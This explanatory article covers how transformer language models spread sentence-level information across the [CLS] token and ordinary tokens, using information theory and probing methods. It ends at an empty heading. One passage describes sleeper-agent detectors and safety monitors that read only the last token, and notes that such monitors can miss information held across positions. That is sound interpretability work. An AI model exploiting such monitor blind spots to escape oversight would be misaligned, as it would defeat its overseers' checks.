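# Where transformer language models keep sentence-level information: in special tokens, in ordinary tokens, or across both

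## What does it mean for a token to carry information about a whole sentence?

A transformer language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of small units called tokens and computes a list of numbers for each one. The model represents the text only through these lists. A sentence can have properties that none of its words has alone, such as being a denial, a question, or praise for a film. When the model's output depends on such a property, at least some of the lists must hold information about it, and the question is which ones.

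People often look for sentence-level information in a single token. BERT, the Google model used in much of the research, adds a token to the front of every text for this purpose. With the models behind chatbots, people often use the last token's list of numbers instead. The lists for ordinary words also hold information about the surrounding text. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, notes that researchers typically treat BERT's extra token as a summary of the sentence, although every token holds at least some sentence-level information. If both are true, it is unclear what the summary adds, and whether the ordinary tokens repeat one another or each hold a different part of that information.

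### Tokens, layers and the grid of vectors

Most models would split the sentence "The film was not good." into six tokens, five words and a full stop. They often split less common words into pieces. BERT, for example, splits "playing" into "play" and "##ing". The words, word pieces and punctuation marks of the text itself are its *vocabulary tokens*. A comma or full stop that ends a clause or sentence is a vocabulary token that is also called a *boundary token*. A token's *position* is its place in the sequence.

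The model first gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "film" depends only on the word and its position, so it would be the same in "The film was superb." A stack of layers then revises the vectors, with each layer adding to the vector at every position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total as a shared channel that all the model's components read from and write to. One part of a layer works on each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions, so any information about "not" in the vector at "film" must have arrived through attention.

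The result is a grid with positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell holds one *token representation*, or hidden state, which is the vector for one token at one layer. The smaller of the two models that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018) has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It adds two tokens to the running example, which makes eight positions. With the starting vectors counted as a row, the grid for this five-word sentence has 104 cells and close to 80,000 numbers. To locate the sentence's meaning is to find which of those cells one would need to recover it.

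### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an *encoder*, which means attention at each position can draw on all the text before and after it. Even the vector at "The" can therefore reflect that the film was not good. GPT-style models, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, are *decoders*, in which attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. This restriction suits models that generate text one token at a time, because the later tokens do not exist yet.

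In a decoder, the vector at "film" is identical in "The film was not good." and "The film was superb." at every layer, so no method could recover the verdict from it. The vector at "not" can reflect more of the first sentence, but that sentence might still end in "bad". The vector at the full stop is the first that could reflect all six tokens. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to select training data, says it reads the last token because no other position attends to every token in the sequence. An uneven spread of information in a decoder may therefore result from the architecture alone, not from anything special about the token where the information is found. If the text continues, every later token can also hold information about the film sentence.

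### Why BERT has a sentence token

Some tasks require a label for each word, such as marking which words are names, while others require one label for the whole text. Devlin and colleagues wanted a single architecture for both. Labeling a whole text requires one vector, so they placed a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), at the front of every input and used its final vector as the aggregate representation of the text. A second special token, [SEP], marks where one stretch of text ends. A *sentence token* is a token added to a text to represent a whole sentence or passage. [CLS] is the best-known example, and later researchers have trained others.

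[CLS] starts with the same vector for every text, so anything it holds about a particular sentence comes from the other tokens. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) shows this in a simple test with two possible answers. A classifier that received the [CLS] vector from before the first layer scored 50%, which is chance. With vectors from the 12 layers that followed, it averaged 95% on ordinary new examples.

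BERT's designers trained [CLS] for a rather narrow task. The model received two stretches of text and had to predict, from the [CLS] vector, whether the second followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. It reached 97–98% accuracy. Devlin and colleagues warned in a footnote that the vector "is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning" (further training on the task at hand), but many later users have treated it as one without that training.

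BERT's training also pushed context into the ordinary tokens. The model had to predict 15% of the tokens from their surroundings. Most of these were replaced with a mask, but some were left unchanged and others were replaced with a random word. Devlin and colleagues argued that because the model could not tell which visible words it would have to predict, it had to keep a context-sensitive representation of each one. We should therefore expect to find information about the sentence outside [CLS], though how much and what kind are open questions.

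### What counts as sentence-level information

*Sentence-level information* is information about a property of the whole sentence or utterance. "The film was not good." has at least four such properties that matter here. Its sentiment is negative. Its speech act, which is what a speaker does by uttering it, is an assertion, while "Was the film not good?" has the same words but is a question. Its word order distinguishes it from other arrangements of the same words. The fourth property is its full wording, which is enough to reproduce the sentence.

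These differ in how much a vector must hold. Sentiment can have just two values, while the full wording specifies every token and its position, and so contains the other three, at least as far as the text alone determines them. Word order is easy to lose. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, note that averaging fixed word vectors gives the same result for "dog chased human" and "human chased dog". Speech act is the hardest to test, because it depends on who is speaking and why. The remark about the film may be a plain report or a reproach to the friend who chose it. Researchers usually test for sentence type (declarative, interrogative, imperative, exclamatory) as a proxy.

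Researchers in this area use "sentence" loosely. The BERT paper used it for any unbroken span of text. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) prefer "utterance", meaning an instance of language that has some meaning and is evaluated as a whole, whether or not it is a complete sentence.

A token's identity alone can indicate a property of the sentence. A full stop is good evidence of a statement and a question mark of a question, before the model has computed anything. The word "good" also suggests praise, though wrongly in this case. Evidence that a position carries information about the whole sentence therefore has to go beyond what can be inferred from the token itself. Finding negative sentiment at "film" would meet this standard, but finding the sentence type at the final punctuation mark would not, unless the experimenter had controlled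 for the mark.

### Three ways to arrange the same information

Suppose that someone can recover the negative sentiment from BERT's grid at some layer. It might be there in any of three ways.

Sentence-level information is *specialised* if only one position or a few hold it. For example, the [CLS] vector might show that the sentence is negative while the vectors at "The", "film" and the other tokens do not. The information is *redundant* if one can read it in full from each of several positions. If the vectors at "film" and [CLS] both showed that the sentence is negative, using both would add nothing to using either one.

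The information is *complementary* if several positions hold parts of it and one must combine them. Four short sentences make this exact, taking "not bad" as mild praise:

| Sentence | Contains "not" | Adjective | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good. | no | good | positive |
| The film was not good. | yes | good | negative |
| The film was bad. | no | bad | negative |
| The film was not bad. | yes | bad | positive |

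Suppose one position holds only whether "not" is present, and another holds only the adjective. Neither position alone predicts the sentiment better than chance, because each value it can hold occurs in one positive and one negative sentence. The two together always determine the sentiment, so a researcher who checked each position separately would miss information that the model holds in full.

The phrase *distributed across positions* is ambiguous because it covers both redundant and complementary information. Before the first layer, the information in every sentence is complementary, since each vector holds its own word. We need to explain how far the layers change this, and the answer may differ by property. For example, a model could repeat the sentiment at every position but leave the exact wording split among them. Information can also be partly redundant and partly complementary,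 so the comparison needs formal measures.

Storer and Zimmerman studied garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into a wrong first analysis, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell." They gave RoBERTa, a variant of BERT whose [CLS] token had no training task of its own, each sentence one word at a time and recorded how a single token's vector changed with each new word. On a second dataset, a classifier could tell garden-path sentences from matched unambiguous ones with about 99.8% accuracy from the changes in [CLS], and 99.7% from the changes in the first ordinary word. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only [CLS] holds the information. But the classifier used a series of changes from successive runs of the model, so the result does not show that the first word's vector in the finished sentence would be enough. Accuracy fell to about 51% for the second-to-last word, where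 only one change was available, so we cannot tell whether the word's position or the shortage of data caused the drop.

### Positions are not dimensions

"Distributed" also has an older meaning in neural network research, and the two are easy to confuse. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described how a network can represent a concept by a pattern over many units, with no single unit devoted to it. Current models appear to work in much the same way, with information spread over the many numbers that make up a vector, called its *dimensions*. Barez and colleagues review the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions, so features must share dimensions. For sentence representations, Nastase and Merlo (2025) conclude in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* that linguistic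 information lies in weighted combinations of dimensions.

How information is spread across the dimensions of a vector doesn't determine which positions carry it. Negative sentiment could be encoded across all 768 dimensions of the [CLS] vector and be absent from every other token, or it could be encoded in a single dimension at all eight positions. The arrangements described above concern only positions.

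### Readable and used

Most of the evidence comes from *probes*, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as sentiment, from a frozen model's vectors. If a probe predicts the property well on new sentences, the property can be read from those vectors. Poor performance is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have succeeded.

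A probe can find information in a token's vector that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that because researchers train the probe separately from the model, its success reveals a correlation without showing that the property plays any part in the model's predictions. For example, when engineers fine-tune BERT to classify sentiment, the output layer takes only the final [CLS] vector. A probe may find the sentiment in the final-layer vector at "film", but the model can't be using it there because that vector doesn't affect the answer. The model can still use vectors at "film" in earlier layers, because attention can pass their contents to [CLS].

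Researchers test whether a model uses the information in a representation by *intervention*: they change the representation while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Belinkov reports mixed results. In one experiment, shifting the vectors in the direction a probe indicated made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects, so the probe had found something the model relied on. In another, erasing properties that probes could read easily did not always hurt the model's performance much. Redundancy makes such results hard to interpret. If five positions hold the same information and researchers erase it at one, the model may do just as well with the other four, and Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged performance does not prove the information is unused. Researchers therefore need to know how information is arranged across positions to interpret unchanged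 performance after an erasure.

### Choosing where to read

Anyone who reads a model's internal states has to choose which ones to read, and that choice assumes something about where the model keeps sentence-level information. For safety monitoring, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) builds detectors that score a single vector, so it needs a rule for turning many token vectors into one, a step known as *pooling*. It considers taking the last token, averaging over tokens, and learning how much weight to give each token. Researchers don't seem to have agreed on where to look, since *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for pooling rules in decoders, compares 19 of them, including averages over content words only and over named entities only.

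Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models whose trainers have planted a harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. The detector reads only the final token, yet it separates triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. But *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which probes models that make forecasts, argues that each vector holds a compressed and filtered version of its context, and that pooling recovers information which no single position retains. Reading one token is harmless if the information is redundant, but if it is complementary, a monitor at the last token can miss something the model holds in full, and nothing in the monitor's output would warn its builders.

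## How does information about the whole sentence reach an ordinary token?

In the sentence "The film was not good", any information about "not" in the vector at "film" gets there through attention, which uses the same calculation at every position and in every layer.

### The attention update

To update "film", the model first scores every position for its relevance to "film". It multiplies the vector at "film" by one learned matrix to get a *query*, and every position's vector by a second matrix to get that position's *key*. A position's score is the dot product of its key with the query, divided by a constant. The model then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. A third learned matrix, V, transforms each position's vector into what that position contributes. The new vector is the old vector plus the weighted sum of these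 contributions:

*x*ᵢ (new) = *x*ᵢ (old) + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ V*x*ⱼ

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. The formula leaves out that real models run several such calculations, called *heads*, in parallel in each layer and also rescale the vectors. The *residual connection* (or skip connection) carries the old vector over.

Suppose each vector has only three numbers, which record the presence of "film", "not" and "good". These three words start as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other tokens start as zeros. Suppose also that V changes nothing, and that at every position these three words score 1 and the other tokens score 0. Exponentiating the scores gives 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.15 across all the tokens, so each of the three words gets a weight of 0.24. The weighted sum is (0.24, 0.24, 0.24), and adding it to the vector for "film" gives (1.24, 0.24,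 0.24).

A decoder uses a *causal mask* to hide later positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, sets the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. "Film" then receives information only from "The" and itself, with weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and its vector becomes (1.73, 0, 0).

| Token | Start | After one encoder layer | After one decoder layer |
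|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 0) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | (0, 0, 0) |
| film | (1, 0, 0) | (1.24, 0.24, 0.24) | (1.73, 0, 0) |
| was | (0, 0, 0) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | (0.58, 0, 0) |
| not | (0, 1, 0) | (0.24, 1.24, 0.24) | (0.37, 1.37, 0) |
| good | (0, 0, 1) | (0.24, 0.24, 1.24) | (0.27, 0.27, 1.27) |
| . | (0, 0, 0) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.24) |

The middle number is the trace of "not". In the encoder, all six tokens have this trace, but in the decoder only "not" and the two tokens after it do. Adding layers to the decoder would not change this, because no position before "not" ever has a trace to pass on. Extra layers do add indirect routes. If "film" gave "not" no weight in an encoder's first layer, it could still pick up the trace from "good" in the second.

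Adding "not" and "good" in a weighted sum does not determine whether the sentence is praise, because that depends on how the two words combine. Once the vector at "film" contains traces of both, the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately, can turn them into a sign of negative sentiment. In an encoder, the MLP could do this at all six positions, so the sentiment would be stored redundantly, but the architecture does not require it.

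### Why training rewards context at every position

Devlin and colleagues argued that BERT's masked-word training rewards the model for keeping context at every position. A decoder's training does too, because the model predicts the next token at every position. In "The film was not", the vector at "not" has to support a prediction of the next token, and the earlier words help with that prediction.

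This explains why a vector holds whatever context its own prediction needs. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) point out in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that later layers also use each vector to build the vectors of other tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) consider whether training shapes vectors for this second use too, and distinguish two possibilities. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things at one position that only later positions need. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, later positions simply benefit from what the earlier position computed for its own prediction.

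A token's vector can help later positions because the model learned to store information there for them, which is called pre-caching, or because the information used to predict the next token is also useful later. "Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" separated these explanations by training a small GPT-2 model "myopically", so that errors at one position could not change what the model learned to compute at earlier ones. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.40, compared with 3.28 for ordinary training and 5.33 for a model that could not read other positions at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, although it was not trained to make their vectors useful to later ones. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

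In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. They used different data from Wu and colleagues, and they also blocked the training signal that adjusts how later positions extract information from earlier vectors, which Wu and colleagues had left in place. Blocking this extra signal may account for some of the difference between the studies. Even so, probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to depend on pre-caching.

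Rofin and colleagues describe a third cause, *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same learned weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help. They studied a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could recover the state of those squares better than chance, but less accurately than the state of relevant squares. Similarly, a language model might encode a sentence's sentiment at many tokens only because it applies the same weights to all of them.

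### What the layers lose and regain

Voita and colleagues tested how the training task affects what a vector keeps. They trained models with the same six-layer architecture, data and starting weights to predict the next word, predict masked words, or translate. They then estimated how much each vector still revealed about its own input token. For each layer, they collected five million vectors for the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted them into 10,000 clusters, and measured how well a vector's cluster indicated its token.

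In the next-word model, the vectors' information about their own word fell from layer to layer. It also fell in the translation model, but less sharply. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding, in which the vectors take in their surroundings and become less specific to their own word, and token reconstruction, in which the model rebuilds the word it has to output.

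The recovery is evidence that information about a word is spread across positions. A position cannot regain lost information by itself, so Voita and colleagues infer that it came from other tokens in the context, which must have held information about the missing word. This inference depends on the position having lost the information, but clustering picks up only the coarse features of a vector and could miss information that was still there.

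Voita and colleagues may have seen a word's identity become less prominent in its vector rather than disappear from it. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran 408 short texts through BERT and trained a linear map from each layer's vectors back to the starting vectors. At the last layer, the starting vector closest to the map's output, among those in the same text, was the right one for 93% of tokens. Choosing among the 58 or so tokens of one text is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, but a trained map can evidently find a word's identity in its vector at every depth.

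Brunner and colleagues also estimated how much of each vector came from its own input token. They calculated how strongly the vector would respond to a small change in each token's starting vector, then expressed each token's effect as a share of the total.

| BERT layer | Median share from the token's own input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% |
| 6 | 14.4% |
| 12 | 10.7% |

By the last layer, almost nine-tenths of the measured influence on a token's vector came from other tokens. The token's own share was still about six times what it would have been if all 58 tokens had contributed equally. It was usually the largest share, but for 30% of vectors in the last two layers, another token contributed more. These figures measure how sensitive a vector is to each token, which doesn't establish how much information it holds about the sentence. A vector could respond slightly to every word without allowing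 anyone to recover the sentence's sentiment.

Most of the influence was also local. Tokens more than ten positions away contributed more in the deeper layers than in the early ones, but the nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth. On average, a word's vector in a long text therefore reflects the nearby words more than the whole text, although [CLS] was an exception. Attention weights alone would have led to a different conclusion, because in BERT's middle layers [SEP] receives a great deal of attention that, by Brunner and colleagues' analysis, has no effect on the output. This is an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink.

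More recent work on decoders supports the idea of two competing roles. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained probes to identify the previous token from each layer of a 12-layer decoder. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the previous token became much harder to identify just before the output. Kim then built models with separate networks for storing context and for predicting. In one model with 12 layers per network, the probe's loss at the final layer was 2.03 in the storing network and 4.45 in the predicting network. This suggests that prediction, rather than depth itself, pushes context out of the top layers. Probing only a decoder's final layer may therefore miss context that was readable two layers earlier.

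### When mixing makes every token alike

In the worked example, every encoder position received the same sum, (0.24, 0.24, 0.24). Without the residual connection, which adds each token's old vector to that sum, all six vectors would have been identical after one layer. In a trained model, attention scores differ between positions, so the vectors become alike more slowly, but repeated averaging still tends to make them so. Researchers call the result *over-smoothing* or *rank collapse*, the latter because a matrix with identical rows has rank one.

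Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that in a network of attention layers alone, the token vectors very quickly become nearly identical if the weights are not too large. Each layer reduces the vectors' distance from being identical to at most a constant times the cube of that distance. If the constant is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than one hundred-millionth after three. The vectors converge faster and faster because similar vectors produce similar attention weights, so the next averages differ even less.

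Real transformers avoid this mainly through the residual connection, which lets information bypass each attention step. One path bypasses all of them and carries the starting vector through unchanged. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the token vectors rapidly became alike. In their theory, the MLPs can also slow the collapse, but they did not seem to help in this experiment. In a simulation with 32 tokens and six layers, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) found that the rank stayed stable with residual connections and fell to one without them.

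Pure attention can also collapse in decoders. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that it collapses whenever there is one token that all the others can attend to, directly or through intermediaries. Under a causal mask, that is the first token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector never receives information from the rest of the sentence. If every vector in the film sentence converged on it, they would all reflect "The" and none would show that the film was not good. Similar vectors therefore do not necessarily all carry the sentence's meaning, so similarity alone is an unreliable measure of redundancy.

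Some forms of collapse can still occur in models with residual connections. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, analysed a simplified decoder that has residual connections but no MLPs. Under certain conditions on V, its token vectors converge on two opposite points as depth grows without limit. Trained models have MLPs and a limited number of layers, and their collapse is milder. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025), which compared token vectors in GPT-2 and in image models, describes a partial collapse in which many token vectors point in the same direction but others do not.

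### What the architecture leaves open

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports a proof that two different texts almost never produce the same last-token vector in a decoder, along with an algorithm that reconstructs the text from that vector. In billions of comparisons across six models, no two texts had the same vector. In this sense, the vector at the full stop contains the full wording of the film sentence. Because of the causal mask, the vector at each earlier position likewise contains the text up to that point.

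But two vectors can differ by too little for an ordinary probe, or the rest of the model, to use the difference. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in a decoder's hidden states and found that it grows with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, which happens after more tokens in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as a limit on how much context each layer can hold, with the model discarding or distorting any excess.

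The architecture therefore allows an encoder to make the verdict on the film readable at every token, but a decoder only at the last two, "good" and the full stop. Only measurements on trained models can show how widely they spread the verdict within these limits, and whether the tokens repeat the same information or divide it among them.

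## How is repetition of information across tokens measured?

Information theory gives an exact form to the difference between repeating information and dividing it, and two tokens are enough to show it.

### Two tokens and one bit

Let S be a property of the sentence with two equally likely values, such as praise and criticism. Someone who has seen neither token is uncertain about S by one bit, which is its *entropy*, H(S). The *mutual information* between a token T₁ and S is the amount by which seeing T₁ reduces this uncertainty:

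I(T₁; S) = H(S) − H(S | T₁)

Here H(S | T₁) is the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing T₁. A token carries one bit about S if it determines S, and none if it leaves the odds at 50:50. The joint information, I(T₁, T₂; S), is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing both tokens.

Under *copying*, T₁ and T₂ both equal S. Under *specialisation*, T₁ equals S and T₂ is always 0. Under *exclusive-or coding*, T₁ is a coin flip independent of S, while T₂ matches T₁ for one value of S and differs from it for the other. Either token alone leaves both values of S equally likely, but the two together determine S. The presence of "not" and the choice of adjective in the four film sentences work this way.

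| Arrangement | T₁ alone | T₂ alone | Both | T₁ + T₂ − both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialisation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or coding | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

To see what the last column measures, divide the joint information into four parts, none of them negative. *Redundancy*, R, is what either token supplies. U₁ and U₂ are what only T₁ or only T₂ supplies. *Synergy*, Y, is what neither token supplies alone but the pair does. Then:

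I(T₁; S) = R + U₁

I(T₂; S) = R + U₂

I(T₁, T₂; S) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Y

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves R − Y, so the column gives redundancy minus synergy. A zero can mean either that both are absent or that they cancel out.

Suppose S has two bits, the sentiment and whether the sentence is a question. If both tokens copy the sentiment and use exclusive-or coding for the other bit, R and Y are both 1. If T₁ holds only the sentiment and T₂ holds only the question bit, R and Y are both 0. The measured values are 1, 1 and 2 in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two arrangements. Measuring each property separately does distinguish them, giving 1 and −1 in the first case and 0 and 0 in the second, which is a good reason to test narrow properties one at a time.

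Complementary information, as defined earlier, includes both synergy and the simpler case in which each token supplies its own part.

### Why total information is a poor yardstick

These definitions give an unhelpful answer when applied directly to a language model. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treat probing as estimating mutual information. They assume that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two tokens in different contexts, which is plausible because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. A perfect reader could then identify the whole sentence from any one of its vectors and work out the property. Each vector therefore contains exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does.

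*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved the similar result for decoders mentioned earlier, that the map from prompts to last-token vectors is almost certainly *injective*, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same vector. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are smooth in a strong mathematical sense, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of picking. The first case is impossible because some weights always separate the prompts, for example weights that make the last position attend to the first token where they differ. The paper also showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into the exceptional set.

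In Shannon's sense of information, every token of an encoder holds every property that the text determines, so the measured redundancy would be as high as possible for all of these properties, whatever the model had learned.

But a vector can determine a text without giving anyone a practical way to recover it. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the vectors at all positions. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then moves on to the next position. They left efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

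Distinct vectors can also be very close. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between two prompts' last-token vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the final layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no collisions, but it reports that the worst-case separation can shrink substantially with longer contexts or low numerical precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found that low precision increased the minimum distance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two works measure separation differently, but neither shows how much information a probe or a later layer could read from the vectors.

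### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the reader part of the definition. One first chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any predictor f in the family can achieve, and usable information is the reduction in that loss:

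Hᵥ(S | T) = min E[−log₂ f(S | T)], over all f in V

Iᵥ(T → S) = Hᵥ(S) − Hᵥ(S | T)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message therefore increases its usable information, even though no computation can increase its mutual information with the plans.

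The choice of V can change the conclusion about how tokens share information. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so under exclusive-or coding its best prediction from both tokens is still 50:50. It finds 0 bits in each token alone and 0 bits in the two together. The subtraction then gives 0 instead of −1 and misses the synergy. A probe with a hidden layer can find the full bit. If one of the model's own MLPs combines the two values at some position, a linear probe can read the answer there too. We can then say that the model has put the verdict at that position, which we could not say in terms of mutual information.

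In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) use a conditional version, which measures what one representation adds to another:

Iᵥ(T₂ → S | T₁) = Hᵥ(S | T₁) − Hᵥ(S | T₁, T₂)

One has to calculate how much each token adds to the other. With a sufficiently flexible probe, neither token adds anything under copying. Under specialisation, T₁ adds one bit to T₂ but T₂ adds nothing to T₁. Under exclusive-or coding, each adds one bit to the other. These two numbers distinguish the three arrangements as long as the tokens hold the property, because two uninformative tokens would give the same result as copying.

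Almudévar and Ortega also proved that if two representations are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are interchangeable for any coarser task derived from it, as long as V includes the extra step. If "film" and the full stop were interchangeable for recovering the full wording, they would also be interchangeable for sentiment. The reverse does not follow, so tokens that repeat the sentiment may not repeat the wording.

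### Controls for probes

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in a vector, because a better probe might find more. Subtracting one such estimate from another can therefore produce errors in either direction. A probe on two vectors has twice as many inputs as a probe on one, but often no more training examples. If it recovers only 0.8 bits under specialisation, the sum is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which suggests redundancy where there is none. A joint probe that does worse than a probe on one of the vectors is a warning sign, since it could have ignored the other vector.

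A powerful probe raises the opposite worry, that it has learned the task from its training examples instead of reading the answer from the vector. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to check for this. As Pimentel and colleagues describe them, the experimenter gives each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with language, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how the model organises its vectors.

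Pimentel and colleagues object that this rewards probes for being bad at memorising, and that the best-performing probe always gives the best estimate of mutual information. This is correct, but their own theorem had already settled the question of mutual information. They conclude that researchers should study *ease of extraction* instead, and mention Xu and colleagues' work as a possible attempt to define it. For comparing tokens, it is sensible to fix one family of probes, state what it is and use it at every position.

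Control tasks don't deal with the earlier problem that a token's identity, such as a question mark, can reveal the answer. Pimentel and colleagues offer a more suitable check, the *control function*, which replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the same word and measures how much information the probe loses. English parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's vectors left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and one on fixed vectors left 0.39, so context supplied only 0.16 bits. In five of the eleven languages they tested, the estimated gain was negative, between −0.03 and −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, so small differences between probes are not very reliable.

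### Cosine similarity

A simpler approach compares the vectors directly, without a probe. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers often take a high value as a sign that the two tokens contain similar information.

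Cosine similarity is a misleading measure of repetition when all the vectors share a large component. Let u = (10, 1) and v = (10, −1), where the second number encodes sentiment and the first is 10 for every token in every sentence. Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, although they encode opposite sentiments. Subtracting the shared part, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. Nastase and Merlo cite several studies that found that word vectors in many language models occupy a narrow cone, a property called *anisotropy*. One of those studies attributes it to a few dominant dimensions. Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting the average vector, or by comparing the similarity of tokens in the same sentence with that of tokens in unrelated sentences.

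Neither remedy helps when two tokens encode the same property differently. Let S be 1 or −1, and let T₁ = (S, 0) and T₂ = (0, S). Each token holds S in full, yet their cosine similarity is always 0. Nastase and Merlo found something similar in the encoder Electra, where [CLS] was nearly at right angles to the average of the other tokens, although probes performed about equally well on both. Tokens can therefore be redundant even when their cosine similarity is low.

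### Training on one token and testing on another

In a more informative test, Nastase and Merlo trained a system to detect a property from one kind of vector, such as the average of a sentence's tokens, and then tried it on another, such as [CLS] or a randomly chosen token. If the system still works, both kinds of vector encode the property in the same way.

If a probe trained on one token's vector fails on another's, the second vector may still hold the property. In the example above, a probe trained on T₁ learns to read the first number, which is always 0 in T₂, so it scores no better than chance there. The experimenter therefore also has to train and test a separate probe on T₂. If that probe succeeds where the transferred one failed, the two tokens encode the property differently.

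Successful transfer doesn't prove full redundancy either. Suppose T₁ encodes the sentiment of half the sentences, T₂ encodes the sentiment of the other half using the same code, and each is blank otherwise. A probe trained on either token would score 75% on both, because it would classify half the sentences correctly and guess the rest. Transfer would look perfect, but the tokens are complementary, and a probe that read both would score 100%.

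Almudévar and Ortega analyse a related method called *stitching*, which can work even when two tokens encode the same information differently. The experimenter trains a small translator, or stitcher, from T₁ to T₂ and feeds its output to the probe that already works on T₂. The score is the probe's accuracy on the translated vectors divided by its accuracy on the real ones. In the example with T₁ = (S, 0), a translator that swaps the two numbers would score 1. If T₁ holds two properties and T₂ only one of them, translation works from T₁ to T₂ but not in reverse, so they take the lower of the two scores. In their 12,459 comparisons between layers of image-recognition models, none of them transformers, stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.

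### Information Imbalance

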